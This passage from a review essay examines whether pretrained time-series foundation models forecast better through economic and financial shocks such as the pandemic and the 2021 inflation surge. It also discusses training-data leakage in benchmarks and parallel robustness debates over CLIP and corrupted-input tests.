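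| Model | 2017–2019 | 2020–2022 | 2023–2024 | Rise from first period to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 1.51 | 14.52 | 2.21 | 0.70 |
| ARIMA | 1.34 | 10.98 | 5.20 | 3.86 |
| TimeGPT | 1.39 | 12.22 | 4.95 | 3.56 |
| Chronos (small) | 1.52 | 10.28 | 2.54 | 1.02 |
| Moirai (small) | 0.39 | 8.59 | 1.18 | 0.79 |
| Moirai (base) | 0.40 | 3.78 | 0.69 | 0.29 |

The claim in the abstract holds for Chronos and Moirai against ARIMA, but not for TimeGPT, and it mostly fails against the last-value rule. Averaged over the four series, that rule ranked last of the nine methods during the pandemic. After the pandemic it ranked fourth, behind the three versions of Moirai and ahead of ARIMA, TimeGPT and every version of Chronos.

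As with time-to-recovery, which method recovered best depends on whether its error is compared with its own pre-pandemic level or with the other methods' errors. In 2023–2024, the error of Moirai's small version was still three times its pre-pandemic level, while the last-value rule's error was only one and a half times its pre-pandemic level. But Moirai's error was about half the last-value rule's.

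ARIMA may have forecast poorly after 2022 partly because the series measure annual growth, which compares each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. If a shop's sales fall from 100 to 80 for one quarter and then return to 100, annual growth is −20% in that quarter, zero in the next three and +25% a year after the fall, so one shock appears as two with opposite signs. A model fitted to a short series may wrongly treat the pair as a recurring pattern and keep forecasting similar swings.

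Few of the differences are statistically significant. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues tested each of the seven foundation models against ARIMA and the last-value rule on all four series, for 56 comparisons per period. At the 5% level, eight were significant during the pandemic and three after it. Chance alone would produce about three in 56 independent tests. All 11 significant results were cases of Moirai beating ARIMA, and no foundation model significantly beat the last-value rule in either period. With seven quarters of data, though, even a large real advantage could easily go undetected.

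The account of recovery in Jetwiriyanon and colleagues' discussion section is nearly the opposite of the one in their abstract. They write that pretrained models "exhibit an even stronger lag" because these models' general representations adapt slowly to new data, and that zero-shot forecasts overshoot once a shock has passed. They recommend correcting the forecasts or lightly fine-tuning the models after a shock.

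Moirai led in every period, but the margin is hard to believe. In the calm years, its largest version had an error of 0.25 points for the goods-producing industries, against 1.34 for ARIMA, although both used the same short series. On US data, as described below, a Moirai model of the same size barely beat the simplest benchmark. New Zealand's figures may have been in Moirai's training data, which Jetwiriyanon and colleagues accept is possible, or something else in the test may have favoured it.

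Two further results add little evidence about shocks. The base version of Moirai had a lower error than two models from New Zealand's central bank, but the difference was not significant, and the comparison covers only 2009 to 2019, before the pandemic. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues also drew 200 random stretches of the data and found that error rose faster with GDP volatility for Moirai's largest version than for its base version. The stretches overlap, and the most volatile ones presumably share the same few pandemic quarters, so they provide much less evidence than 200 independent ones would.

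### The pandemic in US monthly data

Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models*, used far more data, with 120 monthly US series covering output, jobs, prices, interest rates and more. They also chose stronger competing models. A Bayesian vector autoregression (Bayesian VAR) predicts each variable from the recent past of all of them, with a prior that keeps its many coefficients close to simple default values. A factor model predicts each series from its own past and one common factor that summarizes the whole database. Carriero and colleagues refitted both models every month and forecast up to 12 months ahead. They divided every model's error by that of an AR(1), which predicts each value from the one before it, so a ratio below 1 means the model had a smaller error than the AR(1).

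Their main results cover 1985 to 2019, before the pandemic. One month ahead, the median ratio was 0.961 for Chronos, 0.965 for the factor model, 0.983 for the Bayesian VAR and 0.999 for the largest Moirai. Newer foundation models have improved on these results. Chronos-2 reached 0.945 and had the lowest median of any model in that comparison at all four horizons reported, though again only on data up to 2019.

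A separate test covers January 2020 to December 2022. Carriero and colleagues left out forecasts made from March to June 2020 because the extreme errors of those months would have dominated the averages. This is reasonable for comparing average accuracy, but it excludes the loss of accuracy when the shock hit and the start of the recovery. Their charts show an average over the aftermath.

In that period, every model struggled to beat the AR(1). The best foundation models, Chronos and the largest Moirai, did about as well as the Bayesian VAR and the factor model. Carriero and colleagues conclude that the foundation models were relatively stronger after the pandemic began and suggest that they may handle structural breaks better. But the charts show only that the best two roughly matched the econometric models, which sometimes made large errors, mainly in the second half of 2020.

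Monthly refitting is a plausible cause of those errors. Suppose the shop predicts this month's sales growth as φ times last month's, with both measured as deviations from the average. Least squares estimates φ as

φ = Σ (last month × this month) / Σ (last month)².

With 300 ordinary months, a variance of 1 and a true φ of 0.5, the numerator and denominator of the estimate are about 150 and 300. Then growth falls to 50 below average in April and rebounds to 10 above it in May, with exactly average months on either side. These two months add −500 to the numerator and 2,600 to the denominator, so the estimate falls from about 0.5 to −350/2,900, or about −0.12, despite the 25 years of ordinary data.

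A zero-shot model is not refitted to new data, so an outlier cannot distort its coefficients, although the outlier still enters its context. This gives it an advantage over a model that is refitted mechanically, but a smaller one over a careful forecaster, who would drop or down-weight the extreme months. Carriero and colleagues cite more sophisticated methods for doing this but did not use them, so their econometric models were not as strong in this period as they could have been.

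The same study also covers an earlier shock, the collapse of US house building in 2007–2009, which TimesFM forecast almost perfectly 12 months ahead. Mainly for that reason, its error for housing starts over 1985–2019 was 0.48 times that of the AR(1), compared with 0.86 for the Bayesian VAR, 0.96 for the largest Moirai and 0.99 for the factor model. But a model that predicts a collapse a year in advance is not adapting to it, because its input does not yet contain the change. Carriero and colleagues point out that TimesFM had trained on data from those years.

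They also tested the value of such hindsight by fitting the Bayesian VAR and the factor model to data up to 2022 and then "forecasting" 1985 to 2019. Both models clearly beat the foundation models in this test, so the original comparison may have favored the foundation models.

### The inflation surge of 2021

Inflation in the United States rose sharply in 2021, and most forecasters expected it to fade soon. BISTRO, a foundation model for economic data, apparently did better. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements made it by fine-tuning Moirai on 4,925 series from 63 economies. *Introducing BISTRO* (Koyuncu, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared its forecasts of US inflation with those of the original Moirai and an AR(1) model at four dates in 2021.

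In March, all three models forecast that inflation would settle near 2%. In June, after the first signs of the surge, the AR(1) forecast a steady return to the historical average, Moirai forecast an even faster return, and BISTRO forecast that high inflation would last longer. In September, BISTRO again forecast the slowest decline. By December, it forecast high and rising inflation, which was close to what happened.

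Koyuncu and colleagues show these forecasts in charts, without giving numerical errors. The charts suggest that BISTRO responded within a few months of the change. This is closer to evidence about speed than the period averages for New Zealand and the United States are. *BISTRO* (2026), a shorter article in the BIS Quarterly Review, cites the episode as a sign that the model can "adapt to unfamiliar patterns in the data".

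But BISTRO's training data included the surge. Koyuncu and colleagues argue that the model had not memorised it. The inflation figures in training were unlabelled monthly changes rather than annual rates, and when the team repeated the test with monthly changes, the forecasts clearly differed from the actual path. This rules out exact recall, but the model could still have learned from many countries at once that a rise like the one in early 2021 tends to continue. Moirai had not received the same additional training, so BISTRO's lead over it could reflect general economic knowledge, exposure to the surge, or both.

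The AR(1) is also a weak opponent in a surge. If inflation is now x and its long-run average is m, the forecast for h months ahead is

m + φ^h · (x − m).

When φ is between 0 and 1, the forecast always moves back towards the average, so the model cannot predict that inflation already above average will rise further. With φ = 0.95, an average of 2% and current inflation of 7%, the forecast for a year ahead is 4.7%. The last-value rule would have been a more useful comparison. US consumer prices rose by 7.0% in 2021 and 6.5% in 2022, so repeating the 2021 rate as a forecast for the end of 2022 would have been off by only half a point, though it would have missed the peak of 9.1% in June 2022.

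For a fairer test, Koyuncu and colleagues kept 1995, 2005, 2015 and the period from 2023 onwards out of the training data. The table shows, for some of the countries, the error of 12-month-ahead inflation forecasts divided by the error of the AR(1).

| Country | BISTRO | Moirai |
|---|---|---|
| Peru | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Brazil | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| United States | 0.48 | 1.35 |
| United Kingdom | 1.35 | 2.20 |
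| Italy | 2.64 | 9.17 |
| Sweden | 3.87 | 2.07 |
| Average of all countries | 1.03 | 1.69 |

The huge gains in Peru and Brazil probably come from old structural breaks. Koyuncu and colleagues gave each model up to 20 years of history. For the earlier test periods, that history includes the hyperinflation of the late 1980s and early 1990s, which would raise the average that the AR(1)'s forecasts return to. Both foundation models seem to have given little weight to the hyperinflation years, even Moirai, which did badly almost everywhere else in the table. This looks like in-context adaptation, but to a change that had happened years earlier. A forecaster could have achieved much of the gain by fitting the AR(1) only to data from after the hyperinflation.

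The extreme ratios also call for caution in the other direction, because three of the four test periods last one year. Each of those three contains at most a dozen forecasts of this length, and their errors overlap. Koyuncu and colleagues give BISTRO's median ratio at 12 months as 0.851 in their text but as 1.03 in a table labelled as medians. The 1.03 matches the average across countries, which a few very poor results pull up.

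Only the period from 2023 tests BISTRO on a part of the shock it had not trained on, the fall in inflation after the surge. *BISTRO* reports that the model's errors were large compared with the AR(1)'s for the United Kingdom and New Zealand in 2023–24. One possible reason is that forecasting lasting inflation improves accuracy while prices are accelerating but reduces it once they slow down. An AR(1), which always forecasts a return to normal, would have the opposite problem. Koyuncu and colleagues also kept the AR(1)'s coefficients fixed within each test period, so even where BISTRO was more accurate, it was compared with a model that was not re-estimated as new data arrived.

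### What the broad pretraining added to BISTRO

BISTRO can also be compared with models that share its design but were trained differently. Moirai, pretrained on 27 billion observations, did poorly on economic series and made little use of additional variables. Koyuncu and colleagues attribute this to its training data, only about 0.1% of which came from economics and finance. They also trained the same design from scratch on the BIS data alone, and it too did worse than BISTRO, which had both Moirai's pretraining and further training on the BIS data.

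This appears to support both sides of the earlier argument. Training on series about energy, transport and climate seems to have helped the network with inflation and unemployment, contrary to the view that nothing useful transfers between domains. But the general model was of little use for this task until it had been trained on data from the field, which fits Dai and colleagues' preference for large models of a single field.

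However, the evidence for the first point is thin. Koyuncu and colleagues do not publish results for the version trained on BIS data alone, so we don't know how large the difference was, and they do not say whether it was larger in a shock than in calm years. A network designed for 27 billion observations may also be too large for a few thousand economic series. A smaller network trained on the same series would be a better test of whether broad pretraining was necessary.

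### What headline inflation could not show

Watson (2026), in *Forecasting the Covid Surge in Inflation*, asked whether time series models could have foreseen the persistence of the surge from inflation data alone. The models let both the typical size of shocks and the duration of their effects change over time, so they could in principle adapt during 2021 to more persistent inflation. With the data available at the time, models of the overall inflation rate did no better than the forecasters who had been surprised, but models that also used inflation in separate sectors did better.

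Sector data can help a model judge whether a rise in inflation will last. Suppose overall inflation is 5%. This could be because used car prices have jumped while other prices are stable, or because rents, food, clothes and haircuts are all rising by about 5%. The first rise will probably fade when the supply of cars recovers, while the second is more likely to last. A model that receives only the overall rate cannot distinguish these cases, no matter how broad its pretraining was.

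Watson's result makes BISTRO's success in 2021 less convincing. In that test BISTRO received only the overall inflation rate, although it can also accept other series and assumed future paths for them. If flexible models could not detect the persistence from that rate in real time, the simpler explanation for BISTRO's success is that it had trained on the inflation that followed. The alternative is that pretraining had taught it to interpret the same numbers unusually well.

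It also suggests that better inputs may matter more in such a shock than whether the model is general or task-specific. The multivariate models that did better used current and past inflation, as the other models did, but in more detail.

### Volatility in financial markets

Financial markets offer many more observations, and their classical models are particularly good at following sudden changes. In *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models*, Brini (2026) forecast the realized volatility of 40 US shares, five currency pairs and five futures contracts one, five and 22 trading days ahead. Realized volatility measures how much a price moved during a day, based on its changes over five-minute intervals. Brini used nine zero-shot foundation models and eight econometric models, and refitted the econometric models every day on the latest 1,000 days.

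The standard econometric model, called HAR, predicts volatility from three averages:

forecast = β₀ + β₁ · (last day) + β₂ · (last week) + β₃ · (last month).

These inputs let it adapt quickly even without refitting. For example, if the weights are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.25, the constant is 0.05, and volatility jumps from 1 to 3 and stays there, the forecast rises to 1.86 after one day at the new level, 43% of the way. It reaches 2.51 after five days, about three quarters of the way, and 2.90 after 22 days. A foundation model has to beat this four-parameter formula.

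Brini mainly compares models against Log-HAR, which applies the same formula to the logarithm of volatility. The table shows each model's average loss across the 50 assets relative to Log-HAR's, so a value below 1 means the model did better than Log-HAR.

| Model | 1 day ahead | 5 days ahead | 22 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTM | 0.984 | 0.989 | 0.988 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.997 | 1.060 | 1.149 |
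| Sundial | 0.999 | 1.087 | 1.183 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 1.039 | 1.113 | 1.260 |
| Toto | 1.169 | 1.241 | 1.132 |
| Lag-Llama | 1.535 | 1.588 | 1.024 |
| HAR | 0.999 | 1.008 | 1.068 |

Six of the nine foundation models did not beat Log-HAR at any horizon. TTM, a network with fewer than a million parameters, was the only one to beat it at all three, by 1.1% to 1.6%. This lead disappeared at the two shorter horizons when Brini corrected every model for its tendency to forecast too low. For an investor who adjusts a portfolio to keep its risk constant, TTM's advantage would be worth a few hundredths of a percent a year before trading costs.

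The choice of loss function matters for shocks. Brini mainly used QLIKE, which for an actual variance A and a forecast F is

A/F − ln(A/F) − 1.

If a crash makes the variance ten times the forecast, the QLIKE loss is 6.7. If the market then calms down and the variance is a tenth of the forecast, the loss is 1.4. QLIKE therefore penalizes a slow model almost five times as much for missing the start of a crisis as for missing its end. Under squared error, several foundation models did better than Log-HAR.

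These are averages over long periods. The share forecasts run from about the end of 2018 to January 2026, so they include years of ordinary trading as well as the crash of March 2020. Brini also examined the periods before and after the start of the pandemic separately, and tested whether the ranking of the models changed over time. But that test used a rolling window covering 30% of the forecasts, or 529 trading days for the shares. A model could adjust to the crash a week sooner than Log-HAR with little effect on a two-year average.

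Unlike most of the economic studies, Brini's test includes a task-specific model that is both well designed and fully up to date. Pretraining gave almost no advantage over that model. This fits the earlier prediction that pretrained models would have a smaller lead over task-specific models that are kept up to date.

Combining the two kinds of model worked better than choosing between them. A simple average of TTM and Log-HAR matched the best single model, and for at least 98% of the assets Brini could not statistically distinguish the average from the best model. On US economic data, Carriero and colleagues used a foundation model to forecast the errors left by a Bayesian VAR, then added that forecast to the VAR's own. One month ahead, this cut TimesFM's worst ratio to the AR(1) from 1.48 to 1.15. That result covers only the years before the pandemic, so it is still unknown whether a combination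 also limits errors during a shock.

The market data also include a more recent shock, the turmoil that followed the US tariff announcements of April 2025. Models released in 2024, such as Lag-Llama, should not have seen this period in training, but the averages do not separate those weeks from the rest. Most developers do not publish when their training data end, so Brini compared each model's accuracy before and after the date its weights file last changed. A model cannot have trained on data from after that date. Brini considers contamination an unlikely explanation for TTM's narrow lead, since TTM is the smallest model and has the least room to memorise particular series, but still lists it as a limitation.

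## Whether the model had already seen the shock

Developers trained most of the foundation models in these studies after 2020, often on data that may include the pandemic. A model that forecasts 2020 well may therefore be reproducing pandemic data from its training instead of adapting to the shock. The same doubt applied to TimesFM's forecast of the US housing collapse and to BISTRO's forecasts of the 2021 inflation surge.

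Suppose a test gives a model one shop's sales up to February 2020 and asks for the rest of the year. The model's training data could help in three ways:

- They include the shop's own sales for the rest of 2020. This is direct leakage.
- They include related series from the same months, such as sales at other shops or the number of bus passengers. This is indirect leakage.
- They include only earlier events of a similar kind, such as past epidemics and closures. This is ordinary experience, which any forecaster may use.

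When the next shock arrives, nobody will have data from its later months. A test can therefore support a claim about future shocks only if the model had just the data that would have been available at the time.

Data count as leakage if they come from after the date of the forecast. In April 2020, a forecaster in New York could fairly learn from Italian data for March, but not from any country's data for that summer.

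### Test data that models had trained on

*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, by Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, traces the data behind 22 such models published up to January 2026 and identifies 401 data sets. Only 6% of these, about 24, had never been in any model's pretraining or fine-tuning data, so only those could be used to compare all 22 models fairly. Records of Australian electricity demand are typical of the rest. Lag-Llama and Timer were pretrained on them, Moirai was trained on one part and tested on another, and Chronos and TimesFM were given them only in zero-shot tests.

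Overlap is hard to detect because people who reuse data often rename, rescale or trim it. One set of electricity records circulates under three names. Meyer and colleagues also found a likely overlap in the original TimesFM study, whose training and test data seem to include the same hourly traffic records.

The effect on measured accuracy can be large. One benchmark mistakenly included three data sets from the pretraining data of TimesFM, UniTS and TTM. On these, Meyer and colleagues put the advantage of the contaminated models over the best uncontaminated ones at 47% to 184% in squared error. On the other data sets, the best foundation model led by only 0.3% to 14%. (They describe the contaminated errors as 47% to 184% lower, but an error cannot fall by more than 100%. The figures presumably show how much higher the other models' errors were.)

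Aksu, Woo and colleagues made a more direct comparison for *GIFT-Eval* (2024), the benchmark on which Toto 2.0 later did well. The original Moirai had been trained on a small part of their test data, so they trained new versions on a collection without the overlap. Leakage usually improved the results. In the summary by Meyer and colleagues, the original Moirai's average percentage error was lower than the new versions' by 8 percentage points for short forecasts, 15 for medium and 29 for long.

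The gap also grew with model size, from 4 points for the small version to 13 for the base version and 34 for the large one. Meyer and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more from leakage, but their figures allow another reading. Between the base and large sizes, the average error of the original Moirai fell only from 74% to 70%, while that of the clean version rose from 88% to 104%. Most of the wider gap therefore comes from the large clean model doing badly, which memorisation by the other model does not explain. The two versions also trained on different collections, so the overlap was not the only difference between them. (The published table seems to repeat some figures by mistake, so the averages are approximate.)

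### Learning the crash from other markets

Indirect leakage is harder to rule out, because a model can learn about a shock from series outside the test set. Meyer and colleagues tested this on the stock market crash of early 2020. They trained a small transformer from scratch on each of two nearly identical collections of 484 series, seven of which were stock indices. The indices stopped in December 2019 in one collection and continued through 2020 in the other. The test was to forecast the S&P 500, which was in neither collection.

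| Period of the forecasts | Average error, indices to 2019 | Average error, indices to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| January to 1 May 2020 | 217 | 190 |
| Rest of 2020 | 108.3 | 108.7 |

The leaked data cut the error by 12% in the period that includes the crash, although they made up less than 1% of the training observations. The improvement appeared in eight of ten training runs. All ten runs forecast the same crash, so they show that the result does not depend on the random start of training, but not that it would hold for other shocks. One of the seven indices was the Dow Jones, which comes close to direct leakage because it tracks large American companies and moves almost in step with the S&P 500.

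A made-up example shows why a few series can matter so much. Suppose the training data contain eight earlier cases in which an index fell 10% in a week, and on average the index was unchanged a month later. If we add seven indices from 2020 that each fell another 15% in the month after such a drop, the average outcome becomes −7%, because one event counts seven times. A model that has learned this average will forecast the 2020 crash better, but it will also predict a further fall in the next crash, whether or not one occurs.

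The leaked data reduced the error during the market crash, but there is no sign that they sped up the recovery. Meyer and colleagues take the equal errors after 1 May as proof that the advantage came from the shared shock. A simpler explanation may be that they used the index data from July to December 2020 only to choose the transformer's settings, so its weights may contain little information about the later recovery.

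They also cite an experiment in which Rodrigo and Ortiz forecast metro ridership in Madrid in 2024. Training on bus, train and road traffic data from the test period cut the error by 43%, compared with using only data from before it. Almost all the training series were closely related to metro ridership, whereas a general forecaster learns from millions of mostly unrelated series. Meyer and colleagues expect large models to be more susceptible to this effect than their small transformer, but acknowledge that its size in real foundation models is still largely unknown.

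### Tests on later data

Meyer and colleagues want every test observation to be later than the last training date of any model in the comparison. This is a severe requirement for research on shocks. It rules out the pandemic as a test for almost every current model, and researchers have to wait for a new shock. (Brini's check on volatility forecasts, which used the date when each model's weights file last changed, was a step in this direction.)

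Testing a model on data recorded after its release does not remove every advantage of having trained on similar data. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) compares models on seven groups of series collected from five domains, all recorded after the newest model was released. Foundation models kept only part of their usual advantage. It was largest on Wikipedia page views, and the model with the largest advantage there had been pretrained mostly on earlier Wikipedia page views.

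That model was not trained on data from the test period, so what it learned counts as ordinary experience. But that experience is of one source, Wikipedia, so the result is weak evidence that broad pretraining helps. The experience could even be a handicap in a shock that changes how people use Wikipedia.

### A forecaster without hindsight

Instead of waiting for new shocks, researchers can keep later data out of training so that old shocks become fair tests again. *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) does this for US economic data. Its model, also called MACROCAST, has one million parameters, compared with 120 million for Chronos-2.

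The model was pretrained only on artificial series, about ten million of them. Some had smooth trends and cycles, and others contained sudden steps, spikes or switches between calm and volatile regimes.

For each month from August 1999 to December 2024, Carriero and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model using only the figures published by that month. They trained each copy on series simulated from factor models, Bayesian VARs and simple autoregressions fitted to those figures. They also trained it on stretches of the real data joined in random order, which made up 900 of the 2,100 training panels for each month. One round of fine-tuning took nine minutes, but they consider it impractical to fine-tune a model as large as Chronos-2 every month.

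Using the figures as published at the time also removes a subtler form of leakage. Statistical agencies revise early estimates of annualized GDP growth by more than one percentage point on average. A model trained on the final figures has learned from corrections that forecasters did not yet have.

The design still involves some hindsight, because the people who put sudden steps and regime switches in the artificial series knew about 2008 and 2020, just as the designers of Mantis knew about COVID-19.

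The table gives each model's median error across 123 monthly series, divided by that of an AR(1). The results cover the whole period except forecasts for January to June 2020.

| Model | Current month | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACROCAST | 0.959 | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.952 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| Moirai 2.0 (small) | 0.984 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.002 | 1.003 |
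| Factor model | 0.977 | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.007 |
| Bayesian VAR | 1.007 | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.013 | 1.029 |

MACROCAST and Chronos-2 performed almost equally well, and both did slightly better than the econometric models. But no model improved much on the AR(1). A year ahead, the best model's error was only half a percent lower than the AR(1)'s. MACROCAST's main strength was consistency. One month ahead, it beat the AR(1) on 86% of the series, and its error was more than 10% higher than the AR(1)'s on only about 1%.

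The differences were sometimes much larger for individual series. When forecasting employment one month ahead, MACROCAST had an error 0.747 times that of the AR(1), compared with 0.849 for Chronos-2, 0.855 for the Bayesian VAR and 0.873 for the factor model.

Chronos-2 did far better on housing. Its median ratio for housing series fell from 0.884 one month ahead to 0.762 a year ahead, where MACROCAST's was 0.921. This advantage grows with the length of the forecast, as did the one that leakage produced in the Moirai comparison. Carriero and colleagues suggest that the AR(1) handles the slow swings of the housing market badly, but they accept that the larger models' training data may have contributed, and the results fit both explanations.

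### How MACROCAST did in each crisis

MACROCAST's errors in past crises are stronger evidence than those of most foundation models, because it had no data from after each forecast date. Carriero and colleagues tracked its rolling 12-month average error, relative to the AR(1)'s, for five important series.

The model's advantage over the AR(1) was concentrated in crises. It did well around the 2001 recession and especially in the financial crisis of 2008–2009, when it had a wide and lasting lead for employment, the unemployment rate and the federal funds rate. The AR(1) was hard to beat in the calm years of the mid-2000s and 2016–2019. Neither model had a lasting lead for industrial production or the use of factory capacity.

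The pattern reversed in the most recent shock, when the Federal Reserve raised interest rates quickly in 2022 and 2023. MACROCAST did much worse than the AR(1) on the federal funds rate, and it also fell behind on unemployment between 2022 and 2024. The federal funds rate was easy for the AR(1) to forecast because the rate kept rising. The AR(1) was forecasting monthly changes, and with a positive coefficient it predicts another rise after a month in which the rate rose.

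These results do not show whether broad pretraining speeds recovery, because a 12-month average mixes the initial loss with the recovery and the only benchmark in this part of the study is a weak AR(1). Carriero and colleagues also left out forecasts for the first half of 2020, which excluded the start of the pandemic, the shock for which a leakage-free model would have been most useful.

They cite a 2026 working paper by Guerron-Quintana, Kumar and Liang, who found that Chronos-2's lead over a Bayesian VAR was greatest in crises. This agrees with MACROCAST's record in 2001 and 2008. But large crises affect many series at once, so indirect leakage would also help Chronos-2 most in those periods.

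MACROCAST shows that a model can match Chronos-2's average accuracy on US economic data without pretraining on any real series. This fits the results for Toto 2.0, which suggested that much of what transfers between domains is common shapes such as trends, cycles and jumps.

It is less clear how much even this artificial breadth contributed, because the study does not test MACROCAST without its pretraining or without its fine-tuning. The monthly fine-tuning gave MACROCAST specialised economic knowledge that Chronos-2 lacked. MACROCAST may also have gained by learning from several econometric models at once, much as averaging several forecasts often beats relying on one.

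### The dispute over CLIP

Researchers in image recognition had a similar dispute a few years earlier. CLIP attracted attention in 2021 because it lost so little accuracy on shifted images. It lost about 6 percentage points on ImageNet-V2, the newer photographs of the same classes, while most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12. CLIP also had high effective robustness, the measure from Taori and colleagues described earlier.

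In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five explanations for CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the kinds of images, the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts in testing, and the training objective. To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one model on the photographs with captions and another on the same photographs with class labels. The model trained with captions was no more robust. Earlier work counted against the number of images as an explanation, because it had shown that training on a random subset of the data changes a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP was robust mainly because its training images were more varied.

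They also cite earlier research in which effective robustness fell almost steadily during fine-tuning. This may explain why Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who fine-tuned their pretrained models on ImageNet, found almost no benefit on ImageNet-V2.

Variety might teach a model features that work on unfamiliar images, or it might simply make the training data more likely to contain images like those in the test. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tried to separate these effects. About 3.1% of the drawings in ImageNet Sketch had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, a public collection of web images used to train CLIP models, while 0.04% had them in ImageNet. For each drawing, they found the most similar ImageNet photograph and dropped every web image that was more similar to the drawing than that photograph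 was. The filter removed 8.3 million of about 200 million images.

A CLIP model trained on the remaining images still classified 44.8% of the drawings correctly, down from 50.2%. An ImageNet model with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would have scored about 14%, so the effective robustness was still about 31 points. The team concluded that similarity between the training and test images was not the main reason for CLIP's success. But they acknowledged that many other drawings remained in the training data, so a model tested on a drawing of a dog might still have trained on drawings of cats.

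Mayilvahanan and colleagues, much of the same team, later found that drawings, paintings and other renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the supposedly cleaned data. A model trained only on natural photographs recognised 17.8% of renditions, while one trained on a random sample of web images of the same size recognised 39.6%. The photograph-only model kept about 40% of the usual accuracy on most rendition tests, whether it had trained on 4 million images or 57 million, so more photographs did not close the gap.

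On photographs with unusual backgrounds, viewpoints or subjects, the photographs-only model still matched the effective robustness of a CLIP model trained on the full web data. Some of CLIP's advantage therefore does not depend on training on renditions, though the web photographs may already include many of those backgrounds and viewpoints.

Training on a near-duplicate of a test image resembles direct leakage and makes the test unfair. Training on drawings of other things is more like ordinary experience. It is legitimate preparation if the model will be used on more drawings, but success on drawings then does not show that the model can handle an unfamiliar style. Of the four ways of coping with a shock, prior coverage accounts for much of CLIP's success with drawings.

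### Images designed to be unfamiliar

ImageNet-C, an older standard test, adds noise, blur and compression faults to photographs. These faults are common on the web, so newer benchmarks need distortions that web-trained models have not seen. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore invented six highly artificial distortions for *LAION-C*. One rebuilds a photograph from thousands of small pictures, another covers it with unrelated image patches, and a third breaks it into bent vertical lines.

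Li and colleagues tested 58 models and 19 people on these images. The models did much worse than on ImageNet-C, but the best of them matched or beat the best people on most of the distortions. They take this as evidence of real progress in handling unexpected inputs, since the models had probably never trained on such images. The result is stronger evidence of extrapolation than CLIP's results on drawings, but it does not isolate the effect of broad pretraining, because the models also differ in size and design.

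It is also hard to prove that the distortions are unfamiliar. Part of the evidence is that models do poorly on them, but an image can be difficult without being unfamiliar, as the newer ImageNet photographs showed. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that combine images and text, says the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar data is ill-defined for models trained on such varied collections.

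The LAION-C study also includes a small test of adaptation. A large CLIP model, pretrained on web images and fine-tuned on ImageNet, classified 99.8% of the undistorted photographs correctly but only 24.6% of those covered with patches. After further training on 336,000 images covering all six kinds of distortion, it classified 67.4% of the patched photographs and 99.2% of the undistorted ones correctly. Broad pretraining did not prevent a large initial loss of accuracy, but further training recovered much of it. Li and colleagues did not measure how few images would have been enough, or whether a model trained from scratch would have needed more.

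## Whether models follow real changes and ignore false ones

The distortions in LAION-C left the object in each photograph unchanged, so the right response was to ignore them. Forecasting is harder because a sudden change in the input may be a real change in the world or a fault in the measurement. Suppose a counter at the shop's door normally records 100 visitors a day and then starts recording 110. Either more people are coming in, or the counter is counting ten people twice. A model whose only input is the counter's total has to make the same forecast in both cases. If it forecasts 108, it is off by 2 if the rise is real and by 8 if the counter is broken. For any forecast between 100 and 110, the two errors add up to 10.

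A model that quickly follows its latest inputs therefore recovers sooner from a real break, but makes larger errors when a sensor fails. The table shows this for the two moving averages from the earlier example, without noise. It gives the total squared error from each event, measured against the true number of visitors.

| Event | Average of the last 4 days | Average of the last 20 days |
|---|---|---|
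| The true level rises by 10 and stays there | 187.5 | 717.5 |
| The counter reads 10 too high for four days | 275 | 75 |

The short window would beat the long one in a test with only real breaks and lose to it in a test with only faults. Over a long period, the short window does better if there are fewer than 2.65 such faults for each real break. A single robustness score doesn't show that the ranking depends on the mix of events in the test.

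### A benchmark of corrupted inputs

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*, tested 21 forecasting models on six data sets covering energy, electricity load and weather. They corrupted the inputs with four types of fault:

- a brief spike or shift in one series, with its timing distorted
- a disturbance that breaks the usual relation between several series
- a switch to a new level, trend, cycle and volatility, with blocks of data missing around the switch
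- a faulty sensor whose errors spread to other series and cause further gaps

Each fault had five levels of severity, with 20 pairs of clean and corrupted inputs for every combination of data set, fault and severity. The models received 336 time steps and forecast the next 96. The table gives the average squared error for some of the models. The last column is the ratio of corrupted to clean error, calculated for each data set and then averaged, so it differs from the ratio of the other two columns.

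| Model | Clean inputs | Corrupted inputs | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM (zero-shot) | 0.516 | 162.7 | 555 |
| Chronos (zero-shot) | 0.613 | 165.6 | 513 |
| Moirai (zero-shot) | 0.682 | 153.1 | 366 |
| TimeXer | 0.537 | 88.0 | 301 |
| ARIMA | 0.999 | 121.7 | 121 |
| Repeat the last value | 1.238 | 129.5 | 106 |
| N-BEATS | 0.449 | 21.6 | 55 |
| GRU | 0.680 | 0.78 | 1.14 |
| LSTM | 0.733 | 0.78 | 1.07 |

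The three foundation models had the highest ratios of all 21 models, while the LSTM and GRU, two older types of neural network, were almost unaffected. The effect depended heavily on the type of fault. Brief spikes and broken relations raised no model's median error by more than 18%, but the false regime raised it by about 87,000% for TimesFM and 9% for the LSTM.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that foundation models are highly accurate on clean data but the most fragile. Of the foundation models, only TimesFM was highly accurate on clean data, ranking second, while Chronos ranked 11th and Moirai 13th. The most accurate model was N-BEATS, a task-specific network with a far lower error ratio.

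### A future that never changed

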